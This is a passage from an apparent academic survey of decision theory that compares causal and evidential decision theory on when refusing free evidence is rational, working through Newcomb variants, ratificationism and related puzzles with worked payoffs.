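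V(look) = 0.99 × $1 = $0.99

V(don't look) = 0.99 × $2 = $1.98

and EDT agrees that she should not look.

The weather doesn't affect either calculation. If the curtains were closed and the predictor had predicted whether she would go to the window, she would lose just as much by going there. She would lose nothing by hearing about the rain on the radio, as long as the predictor had not based the boxes' contents on whether she would listen. Rain is the button example with different prizes. Looking corresponds to pressing A, the prediction to her genes, and taking a box to guessing what the prediction was.

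This makes Rain a slightly awkward counterexample to the advice to look first. Ahmed and Salow require that a free observation not affect anything that the success of her acts depends on, and looking out of the window meets this requirement because the money is already in place. But when she looks, she learns that she looked as well as what the weather is. Schwarz says that in Rain the probabilities of the possible results depend on her choice. This is right if a result is something like "she looked and saw rain", but the rain itself is equally likely whether she looks or not.

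The causalist and the evidentialist also decline to look for different reasons. The causalist declines because of the box she would later take, and the evidentialist because of what looking would indicate about where the money is. Suppose the agent can commit in advance to taking the white box whatever happens. Under CDT, looking then does no harm, because the white box is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1 whether she looks or not. This fits Maher's general finding that CDT never advises against a cost-free observation if the agent can control her later choices. Under EDT, the commitment makes looking much worse. If she looks, the white box is almost certainly empty, so taking it is worth 0.01 × $2 = $0.02.

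CDT's verdict again depends on what she expects to do. If q is her credence that the predictor expected her to look, looking is worth $q and not looking is worth $2(1 − q), so looking is better if q is above 2/3. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, q is above 2/3 when she is more than about 67% confident that she will look. The causal verdict therefore depends on Schwarz's figure of 0.5. According to EDT, she should not look, however confident she is that she will.

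### Middle Knowledge

In Rain, the agent would do better not to perform the act that carries the unwelcome evidence, but in Schwarz's Middle Knowledge she would do better to let her own choice supply the evidence. In that case, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she is disposed to take when nothing favours either. She can read a note that names the right box with 90% reliability, or choose without it.

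Assume that the psychologist is never wrong. With the dollar equally likely to be in either box, CDT values each at $0.50. But when she is deciding whether to read the note, she isn't yet choosing a box. She has to predict how well she will do in each state. If the dollar is in the black box, she will take the black box unaided, and if it is in the white box, she will take the white one. Hence

U(choose unaided) = 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $1 = $1

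U(read the note) = 0.5 × $0.90 + 0.5 × $0.90 = $0.90

and she should leave the note alone.

Choosing unaided is worth $1, even though each of the two things she might then do is worth only $0.50. When she assesses the black box by itself, she holds her credence about the dollar fixed and imagines taking that box in both states. When she assesses choosing unaided, she expects to take a different box in each state, and the right one each time. Her unaided choice works like a test that is always right. What she will do varies with the hidden fact while her decision to choose unaided stays the same, which was not true of pressing A.

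A similar gap could arise in the button example. If she is really unsure which button she will press, with p at 0.6, guessing after she presses is worth $78 and guessing beforehand is worth $70, so she should wait. She is then in the bystander's position towards her own future act. But a causalist whose credence is 0.6 has reason to press A, and if she knows that she will follow this reason, she should no longer be unsure. In Middle Knowledge, the boxes are tied, so her disposition can settle the choice.

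EDT gives the same answer with a shorter argument. Given that she takes the black box without reading the note, the dollar is certainly in it, so V(take black unaided) = $1. The same is true of the white box, so for an evidentialist the value of choosing now equals the value of the best box. Reading the note and following it is worth only $0.90, so she should decline to read it.

The usual argument for looking first, which Good's theorem makes precise, therefore fails for different reasons in CDT and EDT. In CDT, it undervalues choosing now. In EDT, it fails because the chance of each message depends on the choice. If she takes the black box without reading the note, there is a 90% chance that the note names the black box, because that is where the dollar will be. If she reads the note, that chance is 50%.

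The note harms her only by leading her to stop relying on a better guide, which she would have followed without the note. Suppose she could first point to a box, in the same state of mind that the psychologist studied, and then read the note before taking anything. If she pointed to the black box, she would be sure that the dollar was there. If the note then named the white box, she would conclude that the note was wrong and still get her dollar.

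Whether the agent should read the note depends on how the two guides compare. If the psychologist were right only 80% of the time, choosing without the note would be worth $0.80 under both theories, and the agent should read it.

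## A coin experiment in which looking is itself a clue

Maher's 1990 paper describes an experiment in which an agent can learn both from what she sees and from the fact that she looked. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) works through a simplified version in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*.

The agent is a subject in Professor Finkelstein's psychology laboratory. She has a black box and a white box in front of her, each with a quarter inside. She can bet that the coin in the black box is heads up. If she wins, she gets both coins. If she loses, she pays $1. Before deciding whether to bet, she may look in the white box for free, but not in the black one. Finkelstein has already predicted whether she would look. If he predicted that she would, he left the coin in the black box heads up. We assume that he otherwise left it tails up. She knows all this.

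If 50 cents is one point, winning is worth 1, losing −2 and not betting 0. If h is her credence that the black-box coin is heads up, the bet is worth h × 1 − (1 − h) × 2, or 3h − 2. She should therefore bet only if h is above 2/3.

Looking is a symptomatic act because it is evidence about which way up a coin is and cannot change that. But she can also learn something useful from the white box if Finkelstein tends to lay the two coins the same way up.

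### When both theories favour looking

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz first supposes that the prediction is 60% reliable. The agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 that she will look. Her credence in heads given that she looks is 0.6. It then rises to 0.8 if she sees that the white-box coin is heads up and falls to 0.4 if she sees that it is tails up. If she looks, each result has a probability of 0.5.

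After seeing heads she bets, since the bet is now worth 0.4. After seeing tails she doesn't, since it would be worth −0.8. So

V(look) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2

If she doesn't look, her credence in heads falls to 0.4 and she doesn't bet, so V(don't look) = 0. EDT favours looking.

CDT uses her present credence of 0.5, so we need to know how often she would see heads in each state. The figures above imply that the white-box coin is heads up two times in three when the black-box coin is heads up, and one time in four when it is not. As she will bet only after seeing heads,

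U(look) = 0.5 × 2/3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/4 × (−2) = 0.083

This is less than 0.2, but it is more than the 0 she can expect without looking. CDT favours looking too.

As with the two buttons, the causal answer depends on what she expects to do. If p is her credence that she will look, then her credence in heads is h = 0.4 + 0.2p. Looking has positive causal value only when h is above 3/7, which requires p to be above 1/7. If she is 95% sure that she won't look, her credence in heads is 0.41, and under CDT she should turn down a free look that would be worth taking if that credence were 0.5.

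### How a better predictor spoils the look

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz gets a clearer refusal by making the prediction 90% reliable and leaving the other figures alone. To find the causal value of looking, he starts from the credences she would have after seeing heads in the white box, which are 0.8 that the black-box coin is heads up and 0.2 that it is not. He then removes the evidence provided by the act of looking by multiplying each credence by the ratio of her present credence to her credence on the supposition that she looks. The ratio is 5/9 for heads and 5 for tails, so the chance of losing the bet gets five times its original weight. With these weights the bet is worth about 0.44 − 2 = −1.56. She would make it in half the cases in which she looked, so looking is worth −0.78, compared with 0 for not looking.

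These figures are inconsistent. If looking would leave her with a credence of either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal chances, then her credence on the supposition that she looks must be the average, 0.6, but a 90% reliable prediction requires it to be 0.9. A simpler case shows that the verdict does not depend on this error.

Suppose that the prediction is 70% reliable and the white-box coin is no evidence about the other coin. If the agent looks, her credence in heads will be 0.7 whatever she sees, and she will bet. The bet is worth 3 × 0.7 − 2 = 0.1 by the credence she will then have, but 3 × 0.5 − 2 = −0.5 by her present credence. If she doesn't look, she won't bet. A causalist who foresees this refuses to look, but an evidentialist looks because she compares 0.1 with 0.

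The white box was uninformative here, so a causalist might feel that she has refused nothing of value. The next version therefore makes the prediction 90% reliable again and the white-box coin exactly as informative as it was in the 60% version. For each result, the table shows her credence that the black-box coin is heads up. The last column gives the credence she would have if she started from 0.5 and considered only the coin she saw.

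| White-box coin | Credence after looking | Credence from the coin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Tails | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Both figures in the middle column are above 2/3, so if she looks, she will bet regardless of what she sees. Looking is such strong evidence of heads that the result cannot change her mind. Calculated with her present credence, looking is therefore worth −0.5, the same as when the white box was uninformative, so under CDT she should refuse to look. Under EDT, looking is worth 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

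Ahmed and Salow's principle of Conditionality fits this case rather well, because looking would not make her bet depend on either coin. By her present credence, a machine that read the white-box coin and placed the bet only if it was heads up would be worth 0.083, the same as looking was worth in the 60% version.

### A plan she will not keep

Maher draws three conclusions about CDT from symptomatic acts. One is that CDT can advise an agent not to use CDT for a later choice. We can reconstruct why from the 90% version.

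Given her present credence of 0.5, the best use of a free look is to bet if she sees heads and decline if she sees tails. But if she sees tails, her credence in heads will be 0.80, and she will then bet if she follows CDT. She now judges that she would do better if she later followed another rule, such as basing her bet on the coin and ignoring the fact that she looked.

She updates correctly in both choices, and her desires don't change. The problem is that her later self acts on evidence she would have whether the black-box coin was heads or tails. Betting because she looked means betting in both states, and her present self thinks there is an even chance that she is in the losing one. An evidentialist does not disagree in this way with her later self, because given that she looks, she expects 0.7 from betting whatever she sees and only 0.55 from betting only if she sees heads.

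What the causalist should do about the disagreement depends on how she plans. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she will bet after either result, so she declines to look. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, like Maher, assumes this way of planning, and he mentions two others. A myopic chooser picks the plan that now seems best and takes its first step without asking whether she will carry out the rest. She looks, intending to bet only after heads, but then bets after tails too. A resolute chooser looks and keeps to the plan.

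The sophisticated causalist refuses the look because she cannot count on being resolute. She has no complaint about the white-box coin itself.

### A causal reason to take one box

Maher's second, more surprising conclusion is that CDT may favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the agent knows that she will use CDT for a later choice. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz (2021) discusses an example from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that helps explain how this can happen.

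In Newcomb Insurance, the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The transparent box is empty. After choosing but before seeing what she has won, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. Betting "accurate" wins $25 if she is right and loses $75 if she is wrong, while betting "inaccurate" wins $75 or loses $25. She is almost certain that the prediction is accurate.

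| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

Whichever boxes she takes, she will be confident afterward that the predictor foresaw her choice, and she will bet "accurate". Knowing this, she can ignore the second and fourth rows while she chooses boxes. If q is her credence that the predictor expected one box, taking one box is worth $200q − $75 and taking both is worth $25. She should take one box if q is above 0.5.

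It makes little difference if we put $10 in the transparent box, so that taking both pays slightly more, as in the usual problem. Taking both is then worth $35, and she should take one box if q is above 0.55.

She takes one box for a causal reason, not to get good news about the opaque box. If the predictor expected her to take one box, taking one box causes her "accurate" bet to win, and taking both would cause it to lose. The bet makes it worthwhile for her to match the prediction.

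Ahmed uses the example against CDT. Causalists usually defend taking both boxes by pointing out that it is certain to pay more than taking one. Ahmed argues that, by the same reasoning, they should object to a series of choices that is certain to pay less than another. Yet an agent who takes one box and bets "accurate" gets $50 less, in either column, than if she had taken both and bet "inaccurate".

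Schwarz replies that the agent can never choose a whole series. She does not control the bet while she is choosing boxes, and by the time she bets, she has already chosen them. He compares her two choices to those of two people in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does as well as possible given what the other does, and both end up worse off than they might have been. This seems to answer the charge of inconsistency, since the argument for taking both boxes concerned only the options open to the agent at the time. But it also means that a causalist may foresee that she will do something she would now like to prevent.

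Being able to fix both choices at once would not necessarily make her richer in this example. She would rule out betting "accurate", because another plan beats it in both columns. But the more she leaned towards taking one box, the better taking both would look, and the more she leaned towards taking both, the better taking one would look. Schwarz concludes that she would remain evenly undecided about the boxes while planning to bet "inaccurate", with an expected payoff of $75. Someone who has settled on one box but cannot fix the bet expects $125.

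### Control over the later choice

Maher's remaining conclusion is that CDT never recommends against a free observation if the agent can control her future choices. The argument is easiest to follow in the coin experiment.

An agent with this control chooses among complete plans. If she doesn't look, she can bet or not bet. If she looks, she can bet regardless of what she sees, never bet, bet only after heads or bet only after tails. The first two plans repeat the choices she had without looking, and under CDT they have the same values as before, because looking changes neither the black-box coin nor the bet's payoffs. So, as in the argument for Conditionality, the best plan with looking is at least as good as the best plan without it.

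In the 90% version, her best plan without looking is not to bet, which is worth 0. Her best plan if she looks is to bet only after heads, which is worth 0.083. She should therefore look, provided she can ignore the 0.80 credence she will have if she sees tails.

The argument works only if the states have the same weights in both lists. In EDT the weights can change with the decision to look, so an evidentialist may reject a free look even if she controls everything she does later. This happens in Schwarz's version of Newcomb's problem, where she has the chance to look inside the opaque box.

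People can sometimes arrange this kind of control. The agent could hand Finkelstein's assistant a signed instruction to place the bet only if the white-box coin is heads up. Without such an arrangement, Maher's result does not change her situation, because a firm intention is not enough if she knows she will reconsider it.

### Judging a look as if one had decided to take it

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proposes to change the theory instead. Let U(A | B) be the causal value of act A, worked out with the credences the agent has on the supposition that she does B:

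U(A | B) = Σ_K c(K | B) × v(A, K)

In this notation, an act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. He considers a view called principled ratificationism, according to which choosing an unratifiable act is never rational. Writing L for looking and not-L for not looking, he proves that under his assumptions

U(L | L) ≥ U(not-L | L)

so a free look is always ratifiable.

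The proof is in effect Good's proof with different credences. On the supposition that she looks, the agent's credences already include whatever the fact of looking indicates. All that remains for her to learn is the result, which at that point is ordinary free evidence. Let b be whatever she would do if she didn't look, and let E be a possible result. Since b is still available after each result,

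Σ_E c(E | L) × max_a U(a | L, E) ≥ Σ_E c(E | L) × U(b | L, E)

The left side is U(L | L) and the right side is U(not-L | L). With a 90% reliable prediction, these equal 0.7 and 0. CDT compared −0.5 with 0 because it evaluated the later bet using credences that the agent would no longer have when she made it. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz thinks the underlying problem is that CDT leaves out what the act of looking would reveal, even though the agent can work this out in advance.

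Some of his seven assumptions describe the agent. She trusts the credences she will have after learning, as Skyrms also required. She will know whether she looked. She plans by sophisticated choice, so the value of looking in a given state is the value of the bet she would then make. The first of these assumptions is open to challenge. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people have good reason to be unsure whether they will update correctly, and that rationality can require someone with such doubts to turn down free, relevant information.

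Other assumptions describe the problem. Looking is evidence about the hidden facts, but not looking isn't, and neither are the bets. Her choice at the first step doesn't change any payoff at the second.

Two of these conflict. Her present credence in heads is an average of her credences on the supposition that she looks and on the supposition that she doesn't. If not looking leaves it at 0.5 and looking raises it to 0.6, her present credence must already be above 0.5, unless she is certain that she won't look. The proof doesn't need the assumption that not looking is uninformative, since it only compares acts on the supposition that she looks.

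Another claim in the paper does depend on it. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz argues that refusing to look can be unratifiable, which would make looking the only rational choice, and he illustrates this with the 60% version. He keeps her credence in heads at 0.5 on the supposition that she doesn't look, and finds that looking would then be worth 0.083. But if the prediction is 60% reliable either way, her credence on that supposition is 0.4 and looking would be worth −0.033, so refusing is ratifiable. Refusing can still be unratifiable in other cases, such as when her credence in heads is 0.6 on the supposition that she looks and 0.5 on the supposition that she doesn't, and her present credence is somewhere between.

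Both acts will therefore often be ratifiable, and it is not clear that ratifiability has changed the causalist's decision. Principled ratificationism, as Dziurosz-Serafinowicz states it, forbids only unratifiable acts. He infers that looking is always permissible, which follows only if every ratifiable act is permissible. A causalist could instead discard the unratifiable acts and then choose the remaining act with the highest causal value. In the 90% version, she would discard neither act and would still refuse to look, because refusing has a causal value of 0 and looking has a causal value of −0.5.

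### News about the world and news about the act

Under ratificationism, the agent looks partly because of what her looking would indicate about a coin she cannot turn over. This may seem like managing the news, but Gallow distinguishes two kinds of news that an act can bring. He thinks that news about what nature has already provided should not influence a choice, whereas a causalist should care about news of how much the act will improve on what nature has provided.

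In his terms, the improvement news that A gives in comparison with B is

I_A(A, B) = U(A | A) − U(B | A)

Both terms use the same credences, so anything good that the agent would have had anyway cancels out. A is ratifiable if and only if this quantity is at least zero for every alternative B. EDT instead compares U(A | A) with U(B | B), which use different credences, so those goods don't cancel.

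Newcomb's problem separates the two comparisons. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If an agent supposes that she takes one box, she values that act at $990,000 and taking both at $991,000. If she supposes that she takes both, she values taking one at $10,000 and taking both at $11,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more on either supposition, so it is the only ratifiable act. An evidentialist compares $990,000 for taking one box with $11,000 for taking both, but that large gap reflects what each act indicates about what the predictor has already done.

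Gallow's argument for paying attention to improvement news uses a version of the Death in Damascus case. Someone must travel to Aleppo or Damascus and will die if Death is waiting there. Death has predicted her choice, with a bias towards Damascus. If she goes to Damascus, there is a 90% chance that Death is there. If she goes to Aleppo, there is a 60% chance that Death is there. CDT favours Aleppo when her credence that she will go there is below 0.8, and Damascus when it is above 0.8. So the advice changes as she makes up her mind to follow it. Gallow objects that she learns nothing surprising as she deliberates. He argues that she could have known from the start what going to Aleppo would indicate, and that a theory of rational choice ought to take account of such information before it gives advice.

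Neither city is ratifiable, because choosing either one is evidence that the other would have been better. If survival is worth 10, she will expect after choosing Aleppo that Damascus would have been 2 points better, and after choosing Damascus that Aleppo would have been 8 points better. Gallow's own theory ranks two acts by comparing this improvement news, so it implies that she should go to Aleppo.

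His theory can rank looking and not looking in the same way, though he does not discuss the coins himself.

| Reliability of the prediction | Improvement news from looking | Improvement news from not looking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.7 |

In the 60% version, looking gives the better news and she should look. In the 90% version, if she looks, she will then think she has gained 0.7 by looking. If she doesn't look, her credence in heads will be 0.1, and she will think she has saved herself 1.7, since looking would have led her to make a bet she now expects to lose. Gallow's comparison therefore favours not looking, even though looking is ratifiable. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz leaves open whether his result carries over to more elaborate versions of ratificationism, among which he counts Gallow's, but with these figures it does not carry over to Gallow's.

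That may be a reason to stay with the simpler principle, but that principle has problems too. In Three Shells, which Gallow takes from Skyrms, an agent must choose one of three shells, F, G or H, and a perfect predictor has foreseen which. F has $1 under it whatever the prediction. If the predictor expected her to choose F, there is nothing under G or H. If he expected G, there is $9 under G and $10 under H. If he expected H, there is $10 under G and $9 under H. If she chooses G, she gets $9 but learns that H would have paid $10, so G is unratifiable. H is unratifiable for the same reason, which leaves only F. Under principled ratificationism, she must therefore take $1 when she could have $9, and it is hard to believe that rationality requires this. Gallow's theory ranks G and H equally and puts both above F.

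### The Psychopath Button

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan described a case that creates a different difficulty. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, or do nothing. She would prefer a world without psychopaths, but she would much rather live with them than die. She is confident that she is not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose doing nothing is worth 0, surviving in a world without psychopaths is worth 10, and dying is worth −100. Suppose her credence that she is a psychopath is 0.9 if she presses and 0.05 if she does nothing.

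| Supposition | Value of pressing | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| She presses | −89 | 0 |
| She does nothing | 4.5 | 0 |

Whether we suppose that she presses or does nothing, she would do better to choose the other act. Neither act is therefore ratifiable, so principled ratificationism forbids both. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz acknowledges this and accepts that doing nothing seems clearly preferable. EDT also recommends doing nothing, since it values pressing at −89 and doing nothing at 0. Gallow's theory gives the same recommendation, because pressing is evidence that she has made things 89 points worse, while doing nothing is evidence that she has missed a gain of 4.5.

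With these figures, CDT advises her to press only while her credence that she will press is below about 0.05. If she starts to follow this advice, she becomes more worried about herself and the advice reverses. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* argues that Murder Lesion, a similar case of Egan's, and other problems of this kind are not counterexamples to CDT. Gallow describes versions of CDT, due to Skyrms and others, in which the agent should deliberate until her credences about her own act make the options equally good. Here that would leave her about 95% confident that she will do nothing and indifferent between the two acts. Most people want a stronger verdict, that she should not press.

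Under Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's assumptions, looking is always ratifiable, so a choice about whether to look cannot leave a ratificationist without a permissible act in this way. But those assumptions exclude later acts that are themselves evidence about the hidden facts. Suppose the agent could take a free but imperfect test for psychopathy before deciding whether to press. After she saw the result, pressing might still be evidence about whether she is a psychopath, and then neither of her later acts might be ratifiable. Sophisticated choice requires her to predict what she will rationally do after the test. If neither act were ratifiable, principled ratificationism would permit neither, and she would have no rational act to predict.

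## Looking into the box in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, looking into the opaque box before choosing is a bad sign, and the evidentialist will pay a great deal to avoid it. This differs from Finkelstein's laboratory, where the evidentialist wanted to look even when the causalist refused, because looking was a good sign.

In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, Optional Newcomb, the boxes and prizes are the usual ones, but the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. She then takes one box or both. The predictor has forecast both decisions, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to take that box alone. In Schwarz's version, Newcomb Revelation, she can decline to look for free. Wells discusses a third version in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, in which the predictor forecast only her choice of boxes. The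 reasoning is much the same in all three.

### Working backwards from the boxes

Suppose an evidentialist looks into the opaque box before choosing. If it is empty, taking it alone is worth $0 and taking both boxes is worth $1,000. If it is full, the figures are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. She takes both boxes in either case, because her choice is no longer evidence about contents she has already seen. If she doesn't look, her choice is still evidence about the contents, so she takes only the opaque box.

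She can work this out in advance, so for her, deciding to look is equivalent to deciding to take both boxes. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, looking is worth $11,000, the same as taking both boxes in the original problem, and not looking is worth $990,000, the same as taking one. She will pay the $1 to avoid looking, and would pay up to $979,000. Wells calculates that she would pay up to $799,000 even if the predictor were right only 90% of the time.

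A causalist takes both boxes whether or not she has looked, because by her reckoning taking both is always better by $1,000. Nothing she might see would change her choice, so she expects the same amount either way and the value of information is zero. She has no reason to pay to look or to avoid looking. In the coin experiment, whether a causalist should look depended on what she expected to do, but here it doesn't.

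### The assumption of Good's theorem that fails

Looking is free and changes neither the contents of the box nor the payoffs. The theorem still fails for EDT because the problem violates the first of Schwarz's two conditions for a sound proof, which requires each result to be as likely if she looks as if she chooses any particular act without looking. In Newcomb Revelation, her credence that the box is empty is 0.01 supposing she takes one box without looking, and 0.99 supposing she looks. Schwarz's other condition holds, since someone who has looked gets as much from a full box as someone who hasn't.

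Schwarz shows how badly Good's formula can go wrong here. Suppose the agent is convinced that she will decline to look and will take one box. Her credence that the box is full is then 0.99. Good's proof uses this credence and puts the value of looking at 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which is $1,000 more than she expects from declining. But she is confident that the box is full only because she expects not to look. EDT values looking at only $11,000.

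An evidentialist could instead take the states to be "the prediction is accurate" and "the prediction is inaccurate". The probability of each state is the same whatever she does, so the weights no longer vary with the act, and Good's proof may seem to apply. Schwarz observes that one might then say a different assumption fails, because learning what is in the box can change what an act is worth in a given state. If the prediction is accurate, taking both boxes is worth $1,000. But if it is accurate and she has just seen a million dollars in the opaque box, taking both is no longer possible.

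### Paying to prevent a later choice

Refusing free evidence looks bad, but critics need to say what is wrong with it. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes a principle he calls Weak Desire Reflection. If an agent knows that she will only be learning more, then how desirable she finds an act now should equal how desirable she expects, on average, to find it later. To support this, he imagines a friend who shared her beliefs and values but has since learned more. The friend is not allowed to tell her what he learned, but he can advise her. She should surely take his advice, and her better-informed later self is in the same position as the friend.

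An evidentialist in Newcomb's problem violates the principle. She now values taking one box $979,000 more than taking both, but she is certain that she would value taking both $1,000 more once she saw the contents. Arntzenius traces this to the credences that EDT uses. Her present credence that the box is full must equal the average of her possible later credences, but her conditional credence that it is full given that she takes one box need not. This conditional credence is 0.99 before she looks, and afterwards it will be 1 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty. If her present credence that the box is full is 0.5, the average of these later values is also 0.5, so on average she expects to value taking one box at $500,000. CDT satisfies the principle here because it uses only her unconditional credence that the box is full.

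Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT, but they find its behaviour in Optional Newcomb fairly understandable. The agent foresees making a later choice that she now considers worse, and she pays to prevent it. She would rather keep her dollar and commit to taking one box whatever she saw, but she can't, so she pays not to look. The causalist in the coin experiment refused to look because she, too, could not trust herself to keep to her plan. If that refusal was sensible, refusing free evidence is not irrational in itself. Isaacs and Levinstein think EDT faces a more serious problem when an agent pays even though no later choice depends on it.

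The defence is weaker than the comparison suggests, though. The evidentialist wants to prevent herself from later picking up $1,000 when she can see exactly what is in both boxes. When the time comes, she will agree that she should take it. Her only reason for calling that choice worse now is what it indicates about the predictor's forecast, and her critics deny that this is a reason for choosing anything.

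If she could commit herself to taking only one box, that would solve her problem. She would expect $990,000 whether or not she looked, because the predictor considers only which boxes she will take. But if the predictor had emptied the box because it foresaw that she would look, a commitment about which boxes to take would not help her.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Defenders of EDT can again appeal to the track record, since people who decline to look end up far richer on average than people who look. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a careful version of this argument from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They stress that everyone can see in advance that one-boxers do better, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

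Wells develops the usual causalist answer, that one-boxers were lucky in what the predictor offered them. In his example Bluecomb, an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and gets $1,000. Blue is far richer, although he leaves $1,000 behind every time. Wells thinks that if Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan that detects a property most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack, then one-boxers owe their money to this property, as Blue owes his to his eye color.

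EDT does not recommend Blue's choice, because someone who knows the colour of her own eyes learns nothing about it from her choice of boxes. An evidentialist in Bluecomb therefore takes both boxes. So Bluecomb shows that wealth can be poor evidence of rationality, but an evidentialist can still maintain that it is good evidence when the agent doesn't already know which group she belongs to.

That reply is harder to defend once the agent can look. Suppose some people look for free and then take only the opaque box, whatever they see. Arntzenius and Wells both call such people insane. If the predictor foresees their choice as reliably as anyone else's, they average $990,000 and pay no fee, so they do better than evidentialists who pay. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper in which both boxes are transparent from the start.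 Evidentialists and causalists both take the two boxes and usually leave with $1,000, while people who take one box usually leave with a million. If average wealth shows that EDT is better than CDT, it also seems to show that the "insane" rule is better than EDT.

An evidentialist may say that all she lacks is the ability to bind herself. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended this kind of excuse in 2004. In their example, Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, one after another, and God will expel her from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other slices, taking the next one makes her slightly better off, so both EDT and CDT tell her to take every slice, and she loses Eden. If she could bind herself, she would take a large finite number and stay. They conclude that Eve loses Eden because she can't bind herself, and that this doesn't count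 against the theory she follows.

Meacham rejects the excuse because an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision problem, and a theory's good advice in one problem does not make up for its bad advice in another. He accepts only a weaker principle, that we should not blame a theory for a result that no theory could avoid without binding. That principle doesn't help EDT when the boxes are transparent, because an agent who follows the "insane" rule gets the million without binding herself.

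### The baseball bets

The argument from wealth would also count against evidentialists if they did worse than causalists in some other problem. Arntzenius offers such a problem. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, Mary must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before she bets, a perfect predictor of both her bets and the games tells her whether she will win her bet.

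| | Told that she will win | Told that she will lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | $2 | −$1 |

Mary follows EDT, so she bets on the Red Sox after either announcement. She loses $1 in nine games out of ten and wins $2 in the other, for an average loss of 70 cents. According to Arntzenius, a causalist ignores the announcements, always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

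The Red Sox bet is better in each column but worse on average because how often a bettor hears each announcement depends on which team she bets on. Someone who always bets on the Red Sox is told before 90% of her bets that she will lose, compared with 10% for someone who always bets on the Yankees.

Ahmed and Price replied to this example in 2012, and Wells, who also wants to refute EDT, accepts their reply. EDT never recommends a bet that Mary expects, at the time, to do worse. Before the announcement, she expects to do worse by betting on the Red Sox, and EDT does not advise it. EDT advises it only after the announcement, when she rightly expects to do better that way. Among people who have heard that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox get $2 and the others get $1. Among people who have heard that they will lose, those who bet on the Red Sox lose only $1.

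The reply leaves Mary with a reason to pay for the predictor's silence before the series. Without the announcements she would bet on the Yankees every time, so silence is worth up to $1.40 a game to her. But Wells shows that a causalist who can foresee her own reasoning would pay too. Suppose the causalist hears that she is going to lose. The Yankees will then win if and only if she bets on the Red Sox. She should bet on the Yankees only if her credence that they will win is above 2/3, but if she expects to bet on them, she must think that they will lose. She therefore can't foresee always betting on the Yankees after the announcements. Arntzenius got a different result by assuming that a causalist has no credences about which bet she will make.

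### Equal opportunities

To avoid this difficulty, Wells designed a problem, Newcomb Coin Toss, in which CDT gives the same advice whatever the agent expects to do. A box contains a cheque for $6,000 if a fair coin landed heads and an invoice for $4,000 if it landed tails. The agent must accept the box, either for free or for $3,000, and paying for it brings no advantage.

After the coin toss, a predictor forecast whether the agent would buy the box, and set a light. If the box held the cheque and the predictor expected her to take it for free, it turned the light on. If the box held the invoice and the predictor expected her to buy it, it left the light off. In the other two cases, it tossed another coin to decide. The agent may see the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 not to see it.

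Assume the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and she buys the box, the predictor must have expected this and would have turned the light on only if the box held the cheque, so she is certain to gain $3,000. If the light is on and she takes the box for free, there is still a one in three chance of an invoice. The table gives the news value of each choice after she has seen the light.

| | Light on | Light off |
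|---|---|---|
| Buy the box for $3,000 | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take the box for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidentialist who sees whether the light is on will therefore buy the box either way. Beforehand, she values buying the box at 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000 and taking it for free at 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000. The averages reverse the order in the columns because the light is on for a quarter of the people who buy and three quarters of those who don't. She foresees that seeing the light would lead her to buy, so she pays $2,000 to avoid it, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist sees the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that they make the same choices if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

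In Newcomb's problem, a causalist can say that the predictor gave one-boxers a better box. An evidentialist can't say anything similar in the case Wells discusses, because a fair coin toss determined what went in the box before the predictor did anything. Wells concludes that evidentialists end up poorer in this case because they decide badly. He adds that being unable to bind themselves to a choice in advance doesn't explain the gap, since causalists can't do so either.

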